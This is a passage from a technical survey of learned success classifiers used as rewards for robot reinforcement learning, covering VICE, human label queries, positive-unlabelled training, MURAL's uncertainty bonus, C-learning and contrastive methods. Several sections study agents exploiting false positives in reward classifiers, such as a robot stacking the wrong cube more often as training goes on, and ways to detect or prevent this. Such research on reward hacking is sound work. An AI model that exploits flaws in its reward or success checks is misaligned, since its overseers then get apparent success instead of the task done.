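VICE beat the offline classifier on every task. With the offline classifier, the ant finished nearly as far from its goal as it started, and under the "any" query it finished farther away, at 3.93. Fresh negatives probably explain much of the gap, though the form of the discriminator also differed.

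VICE also beat the true reward on the ant and pusher tasks, which Fu and colleagues attribute to a shaping effect. The pusher result is convincing because results varied little between runs. The ant result is weaker because the true reward's runs varied by almost as much as their average. VICE did worse than the true reward in the maze, where the true reward worked reliably and the agent had less need of shaping. VICE's maze results also varied widely between runs.

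### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

VICE needed 500 to 10,000 success examples per task in these experiments, and it learned only from its newest attempts, which is slow on a real robot. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of examples and sped up learning, partly by asking a person for a few labels during training.

Their first method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), starts with an ordinary classifier. At regular intervals, the program picks the state the classifier has scored highest since the last query and shows its image to a person, who says whether the task is done. The program adds the labeled image to the training data and retrains the classifier.

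Active learning, the study of which examples to have labelled, often favours those the classifier is least sure about, with p near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work well, because it improves general accuracy and they wanted to remove false positives that the agent would exploit. Only high-scoring states can be false positives, and the policy is already trying to reach those states. If a person labels one a failure, that corrects an error the agent was about to learn from, and if they label it a success, the classifier gains a new success example, which is harder to get than a failure.

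RAQ leaves nearly all of the robot's experience unused because the person labels only a fraction of a percent of it. The second method, VICE-RAQ, also uses VICE's automatic negatives, drawn from everything stored so far, so the robot can learn from old attempts. Photographs of success don't include actions, so the program fills in actions from the current policy. A "yes" from the person adds the state to the success examples, while a "no" changes nothing because the state is already a negative.

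On the real arm, each task had 80 success examples, and the person answered 25 queries for pushing the mug, 50 for draping the cloth and 75 for shelving the book. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier never succeeded. Neither repair alone was enough for all three tasks, since queries alone failed on the book and automatic negatives alone failed on the mug. Ten trials are enough to distinguish a 0% success rate from 100%, but not to reliably distinguish 60% from 100%. In simulation, with five training runs per method, VICE-RAQ also came first or tied for first on all three tasks.

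### What the automatic labels cost

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a negative, including successful ones. This does little harm while the agent fails, but the proportion of wrong labels grows as the agent improves.

When a plain classifier is trained on equal numbers of goal examples and visited states, its ideal score for a state is P/(P + Q), where P and Q are the state's densities among the goal examples and the visited states. Suppose a fraction q of the visited states are successes, distributed like the goal examples. The ideal score at a success is then 1/(1 + q), which is 1 when the agent never succeeds, 0.91 when q is 0.1, and 0.5 when every visited state is a success. The discriminator in VICE also outputs 0.5 once the policy's samples match the success examples. In theory, a success still scores higher than any failure the agent visits, but the reward for completing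 the task falls as the agent succeeds more often.

The decline can be uneven. Suppose half the goal examples show a book in the left slot of a shelf and half in the right slot. If the agent spends half its steps with the book in the left slot and never uses the right one, the ideal score is 0.5 for the left slot and 1 for the right. The reward is now higher for the right slot, although both are equally correct. When the agent switches, the difference starts to reverse.

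A real network can do worse than the ideal one because, when the goal examples and the agent's successes differ only in lighting or small details, it can lower its loss by learning those details. Xu and Denil measured this in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which also labels the agent's states as negatives but uses whole demonstrations as positives. As the agent learned to lift an object, the discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of those it had not seen. It was increasingly memorising its examples instead of recognising the task.

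Hu and colleagues encountered the instability on a real robot hand and found mixup and a gradient penalty essential to stabilise VICE with images. The changing reward also complicated their reuse of old data. A classifier for the new task would have given almost no reward to earlier attempts with other objects, so they kept the rewards from the classifiers trained for those tasks.

### Treating visited states as unlabelled

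Instead of labelling the agent's states as negatives, Xu and Denil treat them as an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction η are successes and the rest are failures. This is positive-unlabelled learning, an established method for training a classifier without known negatives.

Write L₁(goals) for the average loss on goal examples labelled 1, L₀(goals) for the loss on the same examples labelled 0, and L₀(visited) for the loss on visited states labelled 0. The method minimises

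η L₁(goals) + [L₀(visited) − η L₀(goals)].

The first term in the bracket treats every visited state as a failure, so it wrongly penalises the classifier for recognising the agent's successes. The second term estimates this unwarranted penalty from the goal examples and subtracts it. With η = 0.3 and 1,000 visited states, the subtraction removes the penalty for about 300 successes without identifying which states they are.

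For cross-entropy, the ideal score is ηP/U, where U is the density of visited states. If η is correct and the agent's successes are distributed like the goal examples, U equals ηP at a success. The score there is then exactly 1 however often the agent succeeds, so it no longer drifts toward one half.

η is hard to know. It should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose its value by trial. If η stays at 0.3 while the true fraction rises to 0.6, the ideal score at a success is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is lower than the 0.63 that ordinary negative labels would give. On the lifting task, the best value was 0.5; the discriminator classified nearly everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when it was high. A designer can compare values this way in a simulator that measures true success, but may not be able to on a robot whose only measure of success is the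 classifier.

A deep network that memorises the goal examples can push the bracketed term below zero, even though the term stands for a loss on real failures, which can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore use a version that stops the term from falling past a small limit. In their experiments, this version nearly matched the expert at lifting and clearly beat GAIL at stacking, even though they had given GAIL heavy image augmentation to reduce overfitting. All the methods did well on the easier walking task.

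A second classifier detected exploitation directly by learning whether a state resembled those the reward model had trained on. The agent received no reward in states that didn't, such as when the gripper left the camera's view. On the lifting task, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward.

### False positives in recent success detectors

Detectors trained on many tasks have become common since these experiments, but they still accept many failures. *Guardian* (2025), a vision-language model trained to judge robot attempts, accepted 91% of successful executions but also 24% of failed ones, often because the robot had handled the right object but left it in the wrong position.

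That error rate is most damaging early in training. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts. A detector with Guardian's rates would accept about 9 of the successes and 238 of the 990 failures, so fewer than 4 in 100 rewarded attempts would be real successes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, and guessing gives 0.5. No detector exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, where a part may stop just short of its socket. When the evidence was ambiguous, the detectors tended to answer "success", the error that an agent can exploit. More reasoning didn't reduce this tendency.

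Training the detector on the same robot model helps. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new episodes from a robot model seen in training. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the detector scored the success higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for robots and laboratories not seen in training.

These figures come from attempts that were not optimised against the detector, so they can understate the problem. *CriticHack* proposes a check to run before training. The designer runs the initial policy once, labels the outcomes, scores them with the proposed reward, and looks for a type of failure that scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. It predicted the result in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In one stacking task that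 the check flagged, training with Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

Luo and colleagues then changed the reward. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and scored the new images. Moving the wrong cube no longer earned any reward. The agent stopped building stacks with the wrong cube, and task success rose from 19% to 82%. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move the objects back.

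### Thresholded classifiers on current robots

Several recent robot systems have returned to fixed classifiers and trained them on harder negatives. *SERL* offers VICE but used an ordinary binary classifier for its own image-based tasks, routing a cable and moving an object between bins. The robot succeeded in all 100 evaluation trials of each task.

Its successor, HIL-SERL, comes from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; not the Luo and Xu who wrote *CriticHack*). For each task, an operator spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect roughly 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, and adds more if the classifier makes mistakes. The agent receives a reward only when the classifier predicts success. The team avoided shaping because designing it for each task takes time and is sometimes infeasible.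 With 20 to 30 demonstrations and human corrections during training, the robot learned in 1.5 hours to insert a memory module, and its final success rate was 100%.

The HIL-SERL classifiers generally exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. But if each image had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, a failed attempt of 100 images would trigger at least one false success 99.4% of the time. False positives must have been much rarer in practice, and the operator could also step in when the robot went wrong.

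*PAKT* trains its classifier on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives and then freezes it. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits unevenly or touches the wrong slot. Fixed negatives are more likely to suffice here than for the mug, because the agent can reach far fewer kinds of state. The robot begins each episode already holding the module, within 2 centimetres of a set position in each horizontal direction.

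A threshold removes the reward for stopping just short of it, but it doesn't remove false positives. With *PAKT*'s threshold of 0.85, a part held at p = 0.8 earns nothing. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In the drawer task, the probability exceeded that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes, and both outcomes again became more frequent with training.

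The same threshold removes the gradual increase in reward that could lead the agent to the goal, so *PAKT* relies on people to guide it there. An operator gives 20 demonstrations before training and takes control of the arm when the policy goes wrong.

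## Can the classifier's uncertainty supply the missing slope?

Fresh negatives correct the classifier's errors, but they don't indicate where the agent should go next. A network trained for long enough may score both visited and unvisited states near 0. Li and colleagues designed MURAL to score unfamiliar states near 0.5 instead, so that the agent has a reason to visit them. They also wanted the score to rise toward the goal.

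### Fitting both labels

MURAL computes its score with conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which moves a classifier's prediction toward one half where it has little data. MURAL scores a state s as follows.

1. It adds s to the training data as a goal example, refits the classifier, and records the probability that s is a goal.
2. It adds s as a negative instead, refits, and records the probability that s is not a goal.
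3. It divides the first probability by the sum of the two.

In symbols,

r(s) = p₁(goal | s) / (p₁(goal | s) + p₀(not goal | s)),

where p₁ is the classifier refitted with s labelled 1, and p₀ is the one refitted with s labelled 0.

If s is far from all the training examples, the classifier can fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is close to one half. If s lies among many negatives, the classifier can't fit a goal label at s without getting the nearby negatives wrong, so p₁ and the score are low.

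The theoretical case for CNML is that it minimizes worst-case regret, the gap in log-likelihood between a prediction and the best fit by a learner who knows the true label. MURAL gives the agent r(s) as the reward at every step and, like VICE, uses the states the agent visits as negative examples.

### A bonus for rarely visited states

Suppose the classifier has a separate parameter for each state, so that an example of one state has no effect on the score of another. Let G be the number of goal examples at s and N the number of visits. The best-fitting probability is then just the fraction of goal labels at s. Adding a goal label gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding a negative gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the theorem that Li and colleagues prove:

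r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

| Goal examples G | Visits N | Ordinary classifier, G/(N + G) | CNML score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Without goal examples at s, the score is 1/(N + 2), which depends only on N, the number of times the agent has visited s. This is a count-based exploration bonus, an extra reward for rarely visited states. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a more common version, 1/√(N + 1), which falls more slowly. After 98 visits it is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the classifier's score.

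Such a bonus can get an agent away from a wall. In the five-by-five grid, a score based on straight-line distance fell along the first part of the detour. Suppose the agent has visited the start 98 times, the cell at (1, 4) twice and the opening at (2, 4) never. Their CNML scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.50, so the score rises toward the opening. But an unvisited corner on the near side of the wall also scores 0.50, so the agent has no reason to prefer the opening until it has visited the corner a few times.

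Exploration bonuses also change the task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore argues that they should fade to zero as the agent learns its environment. The bonus 1/(N + 2) fades to zero if N counts every visit, but MURAL trains its classifier on a sample of only 1,024 visited states and 1,024 goal examples. If the agent divides its time evenly among 256 cells, each cell appears about four times among the sampled visits, so its bonus stays near 1/6 however long training lasts.

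A single goal cell with all 1,024 goal examples would score 0.995 in that case, so it would still be the best place to be. But if all the sampled visits were to the goal cell, its score would be 1,025/2,050, or 0.5, the same as a cell the agent has never seen. The sample also includes older visits, which keep the score from falling quite that far.

### Where the direction toward the goal comes from

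A count bonus doesn't depend on where the goal is, so any guidance toward it must come from generalisation, the effect of examples at one state on the scores of others. But generalisation alone isn't enough. In the example of the mug on the track, the negatives are at 0 centimetres, the goal examples are at 10, and the logit is a straight line. For a mug anywhere in between, the program can fit a goal label by putting a steep boundary just before the mug, and a negative label by putting it just after. Both fits are nearly perfect, so the CNML score is 0.5 from just past 0 to just short of 10.

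A slope appears once something limits how sharply the classifier can change. With 100 examples at each end and the logit's slope capped at 1 per centimetre, the CNML score is 0.08 at 2 centimetres, 0.5 at 5 and 0.92 at 8. An ordinary classifier with the same cap also has a slope, so the slope comes from the cap rather than from the classifier's uncertainty.

Li and colleagues say that their method can learn a smooth reward toward the goal if states that are few steps apart also tend to have similar descriptions, though the match doesn't have to be perfect.

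The MURAL paper tested the assumption by dividing a maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffling the cells' coordinates, so that having similar coordinates no longer meant being close together in the maze. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, though it did worse than with the true coordinates. VICE did much worse than in the original maze. The bonus for rare states was therefore often enough on its own in a space this small, but generalisation made learning more effective.

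A comparison of four reward maps shows the same two parts. The agent starts in the top left corner of a zigzag maze, and the goal examples are at the bottom right.

- An ordinary classifier trained to convergence is flat almost everywhere and amounts to a sparse reward.
- With weight decay or early stopping, it is smoother but has misleading local peaks and doesn't locate the goal accurately.
- The ideal CNML scores, computed from visit counts on a grid, are high wherever the agent has rarely been.
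- MURAL's scores resemble those counts in visited areas and also rise toward the goal.

### Making the refits affordable

Exact CNML needs two complete refits for every state it scores. To avoid them, MURAL uses meta-learning, which trains a network so that it can adapt quickly to new tasks. Here each task consists of the dataset plus one of its own points, relabelled as either a goal or a negative. Training looks for starting weights θ from which a single gradient step,

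θ′ = θ − α∇L(dataset plus the relabelled point),

comes close to the complete refit. L is the classification loss and α the step size. To score a new state, the program takes one such step for each label and normalises the two resulting probabilities as before.

| | Ordinary classifier | MURAL | Exact refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one state | 0.0004–0.0005 s | 0.008–0.009 s | 15–21 s |
| Training round of 1,000 steps | 20–48 s | 39–74 s | 4.2–5.8 hours (estimated) |

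With exact refits, 100,000 steps in a maze would take more than two weeks. MURAL takes 1.4 to 2 times as long per round as an ordinary classifier.

The approximation introduces its own distance measure. A single added point has little influence on a gradient computed from thousands of others, so MURAL gives more weight to examples near the state it is scoring. The weight falls exponentially with straight-line distance and reaches 0.1 at a distance the designer chooses. In the mazes, which are 8 units across, that distance is 0.5, so an example 1 unit away has a weight of 0.01. The formula ignores walls, so an example on the far side of a thin wall counts as a close neighbour.

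A more exact approximation might even give less direction. Li and colleagues report that extra gradient steps bring the scores in the maze closer to the ideal ones, which depend on visit counts and not on where the goal is. They used one step because it worked well enough. Part of the useful slope may therefore come from approximation error that more steps would remove.

### Results on seven simulated tasks

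The tests covered two mazes, three tasks for a robot arm (pushing a puck, opening a door and lifting a ball), a four-legged ant in a maze, and a robot hand that had to reposition an object. Each task had 150 goal examples. The classifier received coordinates and joint positions instead of images, and for the hand it received only the object's position.

MURAL did better than the earlier methods on all seven tasks, with five runs per task. The earlier methods included VICE and a method that learns the number of steps between states and was given the exact goal state. VICE's settings were tuned separately for each task and included mixup and weight decay, so MURAL also outperformed a smoothed classifier.

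MURAL also beat methods that combine VICE with a separate novelty bonus. The bonus used true visit counts in the mazes and random network distillation on the arm. Random network distillation rewards states where one network predicts another's outputs poorly. A reward based on straight-line distance was a stronger baseline, and MURAL did about as well or better. Several of the other methods moved closer to the goal and then got stuck, so their success rates stayed low.

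MURAL performed much worse in two ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what they contribute. The first took one gradient step without the meta-learning. The second trained the CNML classifier on visited states alone and added its score to an ordinary classifier's, which separated the novelty bonus from the goal examples. The second result suggests that MURAL's classifier does more than count visits.

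The agent's exploration also fits this explanation. In the maze Li and colleagues examined, the agent had covered only about 70% of the state space at convergence, and it favoured states that brought it closer to the goal. VICE got stuck at a point close to the goal in coordinates. In the ball-lifting task, MURAL's score rose toward the successful height even when the arm had never lifted the ball that far. This task favours generalisation because there are no obstacles between the table and the goal.

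These experiments all took place in simulation, where an agent can try unfamiliar states without breaking anything, so they don't show how useful the method would be on real robots. Camera images would also be a harder input, because straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor guide to which examples are similar. A change in lighting could make a familiar position look new and earn the agent a bonus.

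### Adding step distance

*Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) introduces OUTPACE, which keeps CNML but uses it to choose intermediate goals for the agent to practise, not as the reward. The reward for reaching these goals comes from a separate function f, trained on the agent's own transitions.

Durugkar and colleagues train f to be higher at the practice goals and lower at visited states, and they penalise any change of more than 1 in a single step. In the grid, the real route from the start to the goal is 10 steps long, so f could differ by as much as 10 between them. The agent's reward is f at its current state minus f at the practice goal.

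To pick practice goals, OUTPACE searches the states the agent has already reached for those with a low value of

−log r(s) − L·f(s),

where r(s) is the CNML score and L sets the weight of f. The first term favours states that look uncertain or successful, and the second favours states many steps from the start. A matching algorithm then assigns one practice goal to each goal example. Early in training, the practice goals lie at the edge of the explored area. Once the agent finds the real goal, the CNML score there approaches 1, and the practice goals move to it.

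Cho and colleagues found that both terms were necessary. With CNML alone, the practice goals changed erratically because numerical errors made some states near the start look uncertain. With f alone, the goals could get stuck because f is reliable only in areas the agent has explored. Replacing the reward from f with a sparse reward also made learning worse.

The full OUTPACE method was the only one of eight to move its practice goals steadily toward the real ones in all six simulated tasks, which included three mazes. Six of the seven competitors trained on a sparse reward, though, so the reward from f probably accounts for some of the difference. MURAL was not among the competitors, so the experiments don't show how much better OUTPACE is than using the CNML score directly. The computation required for meta-learning remained a problem.

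*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, introduces D2C, a method that removes the meta-learning. D2C trains one network with several outputs, each of which must classify the goal examples and visited states correctly. On states drawn at random from the whole space, training makes the outputs as independent of each other as possible. With two outputs, an unfamiliar state might get a 0 from one and a 1 from the other, for an average of 0.5. Computing the average takes a single pass through the network.

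D2C uses the average as its reward, but it still needs practice goals. Without them, it performed worse in mazes with complicated layouts, likely because the average is close to 0 throughout the explored area, so the agent has no slope to follow toward a distant goal until it reaches the edge of that area. The method also needs to know the bounds of the state space, and Cho and colleagues say it would be difficult to extend to images.

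An explicit measure of uncertainty may not always be necessary. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that learns features of states while pursuing a single goal. The reward implied by these features changes as the agent learns, encouraging exploration until the agent reaches the goal and returns to the goal afterwards. From their experiments, they attribute this change to low-rank features, which describe many states with few independent numbers, and not to neural networks as such.

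### Rewarding uncertainty or withholding reward

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do the opposite and lower the reward when uncertainty is high. They often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), this is the most common approach for the reward models used to train language models from human feedback. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) sets the reward to the ensemble's average, or to zero when the members disagree too much. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead measures disagreement among value estimates and lowers the reward accordingly. *VLAW* (2026) uses a single vision-language model and counts a robot's attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives.

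*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a confidence requirement can keep a failed attempt from earning more than a successful one. Its model compares short clips of the robot with clips from one successful demonstration. The robot earns 1 whenever a confident match puts it further along the demonstration than before, and 0 otherwise. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one with the confidence requirement, and about 1.89 times as much without it. But too strict a requirement hurt learning, because it blocked rewards for real progress.

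The two approaches suit different situations. MURAL can reward uncertainty because, as in VICE, fresh negatives soon remove a mistaken reward. If the reward model is frozen, the agent can collect the bonus indefinitely. RARM also needs an exploration bonus less, since the demonstration already shows a route to the goal.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a third approach and trains a policy on a distribution of possible reward functions. The policy learns several behaviours, each best under some of those functions. On mathematics problems graded by a set of unreliable judges, this approach was more robust than a cautious ensemble.

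Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SLOPE* that novelty and disagreement need not reflect progress on the task. Their method instead uses an optimistic estimate of returns as the shaping potential. It estimates the upper end of the range of returns that could follow from a state, so that a few successes aren't averaged away among many failures. It outperformed the leading alternatives across more than 30 tasks and also worked on real robots. But it needs a true success signal and uses demonstrations, whereas MURAL needs only examples of the goal.

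Some measures of uncertainty now need less computation than MURAL's. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a relative of CNML that keeps the network's features fixed and calculates the effect of refitting the last layer with a formula instead of gradient steps. The paper uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs, not to reward agents. Because the features stay fixed, this method too can only detect differences that those features already capture.

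Current robot reward models often lack a usable measure of uncertainty. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of them on videos of real robots, including some in which the camera didn't show whether the task was done. No model's output indicated that this view was missing. A designer who wanted to reward uncertainty, or to withhold reward because of it, would need a separate way to measure it.

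## What changes if the classifier predicts later success?

Goal labels contain no information about which states follow which, so MURAL's score guides the agent toward the goal only where states with similar descriptions happen to be a few steps apart. A designer can add that information by labelling each image according to whether the mug ends up on the coaster later, rather than whether it is there already. An image of the gripper moving around to the far side of the mug, which is a negative example for a goal classifier, then becomes a positive one if the episode went on to succeed.

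The ideal score also changes, to the fraction of visits to a state that led to success. This is the state's undiscounted value under the policy that collected the data. With discounting, earlier successes count for more. For the earlier five-by-five grid with the wall, the table compares the goal classifier's p with the discounted value (γ = 0.9) for an agent that takes the shortest route.

| Cell | Steps left | Goal classifier's p | Ideal future-success score |
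|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the start | 10 | 0.119 | 0.387 |
| (1, 4), top of the detour | 6 | 0.001 | 0.590 |
| (3, 2) | 2 | 0.119 | 0.900 |
| (3, 1) | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The future-success score rises with every move around the wall. Without discounting, it would be 1 in every cell, because this agent always reaches the goal. The rise therefore depends on either discounting or a policy that sometimes fails.

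Since the classifier's score estimates value, the designer doesn't need to give it as a reward at every step. The policy can use the score directly to choose actions, or the designer can use it as the potential in potential-based shaping.

### C-learning and its recursive label

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, train a classifier that works for any goal state g. For each recorded state s and action a, the program draws a random number of steps, which is 1 with probability 1 − γ, 2 with probability (1 − γ)γ, and so on. The state that many steps later is a positive, and a state from a random point in the data is a negative. The ideal classifier C is again a ratio of densities, and its odds are

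C / (1 − C) = p(g later | s, a) / p(g),

where p(g) is how common g is in the data. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to g.

Recorded episodes show which states an old policy reached, but the agent needs to predict which states its current policy would reach. C-learning does this with a recursion. The probability of being at g later is (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is g, plus γ times the same probability calculated from the next state, with the next action chosen by the current policy. This recursion gives two kinds of training example.

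1. The program treats the actual next state as the goal, with label 1 and weight 1 − γ.
2. It treats a random state as the goal, with label γw / (1 + γw) and weight 1 + γw. Here w is the classifier's own odds for that goal at the next state and action.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.8 at the next state. The odds there are w = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The label's odds are 0.9 times that, or 3.6, so the label is 3.6 / 4.6, or about 0.78. Information about reaching g thus spreads backward through the recorded transitions, with the odds shrinking by a tenth at each step. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy when the classifier stores a separate value for every combination of state, action and goal.

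The method closely resembles Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, in which the program takes an old episode and treats some other state as its goal. Designers had used trial and error to decide how often to pick a random state as this goal instead of the next state. The C-learning analysis predicts that the best fraction of random goals is (1 + γ)/2, or 0.95 when γ = 0.9, and experiments confirmed this almost exactly. In a continuous version of a grid world, Q-learning's predictions of future states had more than three times the error of C-learning's when the data came from the policy under study. With data from another policy, C-learning's error was 14% lower. On simulated control tasks, C-learning matched the best earlier methods, and it clearly beat them at moving objects with a robot arm.

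### Learning from examples of success

C-learning needs a specific goal state, but the designer of a goal classifier usually has a set of success examples instead. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) adapts the recursion to this case. Success examples are labelled 1, as in an ordinary goal classifier. States the agent visits are labelled γw / (1 + γw) instead of 0, where w is the odds of later success at the next state. The policy then favours the actions the classifier scores highest, with no separate reward.

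The method needs some recorded transitions that lead to states resembling the success examples. Without them, w is 0 everywhere, every visited state has label 0, and the classifier is an ordinary goal classifier again. If the classifier keeps a separate number for each state, each update then multiplies the odds of every visited state by γ, so the odds shrink towards 0. A neural network may generalise from the success examples to nearby states, but it then relies on similarity between descriptions, as MURAL does.

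Success examples also don't determine how reliably each state counts as a success. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly works near the floor. If the program assumes that both visit states equally often, it rates the high shelf as a better place for objects, because the shelf appears often in the examples and rarely in the robot's data. They point out that VICE and similar methods make this assumption implicitly, and they analyse a cautious alternative that optimises for the worst case over how often the person visited each state. The best policy then tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest.

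The method learned seven simulated manipulation tasks from 200 success examples each, outperforming VICE and the other methods compared on every task. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer a nail, while the other methods made no progress on either task. It also learned from camera images to reach for objects of sizes that weren't in the examples, but it struggled with harder image-based tasks. Its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. A poorly calibrated classifier can still produce a good policy if it ranks actions correctly, but using a threshold on its probabilities to judge success would be riskier.

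### Contrastive learning of goal-reaching values

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drop the recursion and train directly on recorded futures. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score is their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training raises the score when g followed s and a, and lowers it when g comes from elsewhere in the data. The score is a logit, and its ideal value is log(p(g later | s, a) / p(g)), the logarithm of the odds in C-learning.

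This approach is simpler than C-learning but depends more on where the data came from. The score describes the average behaviour of all the policies that collected the data, including when they were pursuing other goals. In the grid, if the agent mostly visited (1, 4) on its way to other cells on that side of the wall, the goal will rarely follow (1, 4) in the data, so the score there will be low even though the cell is on the shortest route. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still improves if the program discards episodes that would have been much more or less likely if the agent had been pursuing the goal it actually reached. They left this filter out of their main experiments because it can hurt performance.

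The method was the only one in the comparison that learned to move an object between bins, whether from coordinates or from images, though with images it succeeded less than half the time. When trained only on recorded data to steer a simulated ant through mazes, it beat all the alternatives on five of six datasets. In the largest mazes, it beat the best alternative by 7 to 9 percentage points.

Later work has built on this result. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that deeper networks substantially improve contrastive learning on hard goal-reaching tasks but don't consistently improve other methods. The paper's own method also rewards staying at the goal. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive scores with PPO, which learns only from its newest data. This method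 needs no reward function.

### Success visitation matching

When the agent has a true success signal, it can sort its own episodes into successes and failures and learn what distinguishes them. Tsao and colleagues do this in success visitation matching. For each step h of an episode, let w⁺(s, a) be the fraction of successful episodes in which the agent was in state s and took action a at that step, and let w⁻(s, a) be the same fraction for failed episodes. The reward is

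r(s, a) = (1 if the task is done, otherwise 0) + λ · clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))),

where clip limits the logarithm to the range from −β to β, and λ sets its weight. An action that appears in no successful episode earns −λβ, the minimum. This includes actions the agent has never tried, so the reward discourages the unfamiliar, whereas MURAL encourages it.

Suppose 20 of 100 episodes succeeded, and the agent took a certain action in 10 of the successes and 10 of the failures. Then w⁺ is 0.5, w⁻ is 0.125, and the log-ratio is log 4, or 1.39. Episodes with the action succeeded half the time, compared with a fifth overall. The log-ratio always equals the logit of the success rate after an action minus the logit of the overall success rate, so the agent gets more reward for actions that are followed by success more often than its average.

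Counting is impossible with camera images, so a classifier f estimates the ratio as f / (1 − f).

1. Run the starting policy for some episodes (20 in the experiments) and sort them into successes and failures.
2. Train f to separate the states and actions of the two groups, drawing equally from both.
3. Run the current policy for an episode and add it to the group it belongs in.
4. Update f, then update the policy using the new reward.
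5. Return to step 3.

Unlike in VICE, the agent's own successes become positive training examples, so the reward for them doesn't shrink as the agent improves. This works only because something other than the classifier decides which episodes succeeded.

### Why the best policy survives in a deterministic system

Because the agent receives this reward at every step, its best policy may be to linger or avoid detours. But Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the chance of success if each action has a fixed outcome, episodes have a fixed length, and the fractions come from exact counts. This holds for any set of recorded episodes and any positive λ and β.

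The proof depends on dead states, from which the agent can no longer succeed in the time left. All other states are live.

- No successful episode can have passed through a dead state at that step, so w⁺ is 0 and the reward is −λβ. Everything that follows a dead state is also dead. With m steps left, the agent therefore earns exactly −λβm, whatever it does.
- From a live state, the agent can still finish the task. It earns 1 for doing so and never less than −λβ on any step, so its total is at least 1 − λβm.
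- Entering a dead state when a live one is available therefore always costs at least 1, so the best policy stays in live states. If the agent has not finished earlier, the only live states at the last step are those in which the task is done.

The guarantee covers success at any point before the time limit, so an agent may still take a longer route that collects more reward along the way.

The argument fails when outcomes are random, because success from a state can then be possible but not certain. Suppose a robot can carry a mug to the coaster by two routes, each ten steps long. The safe route succeeds 90% of the time. The risky one ends with a slippery patch and succeeds 1% of the time, but the robot has tried it once and succeeded. With λ = 0.05 and β = 20, the settings in the main simulated experiments, the extra reward per step lies between −1 and 1.

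| | Safe route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 9 successes, 1 failure | 1 success |
| w⁺ and w⁻ | 0.9 and 1 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Extra reward per step | −0.005 | +1 |
| Extra reward over ten steps | −0.05 | +10 |
| Expected reward for the final state | 1.70 | −0.97 |
| Expected total | 1.65 | 9.03 |

The reward for the final state is 2 if the mug is on the coaster (1 for success and 1 extra) and −1 if it is on the floor. The policy with the highest expected reward takes the risky route and fails 99 times in 100.

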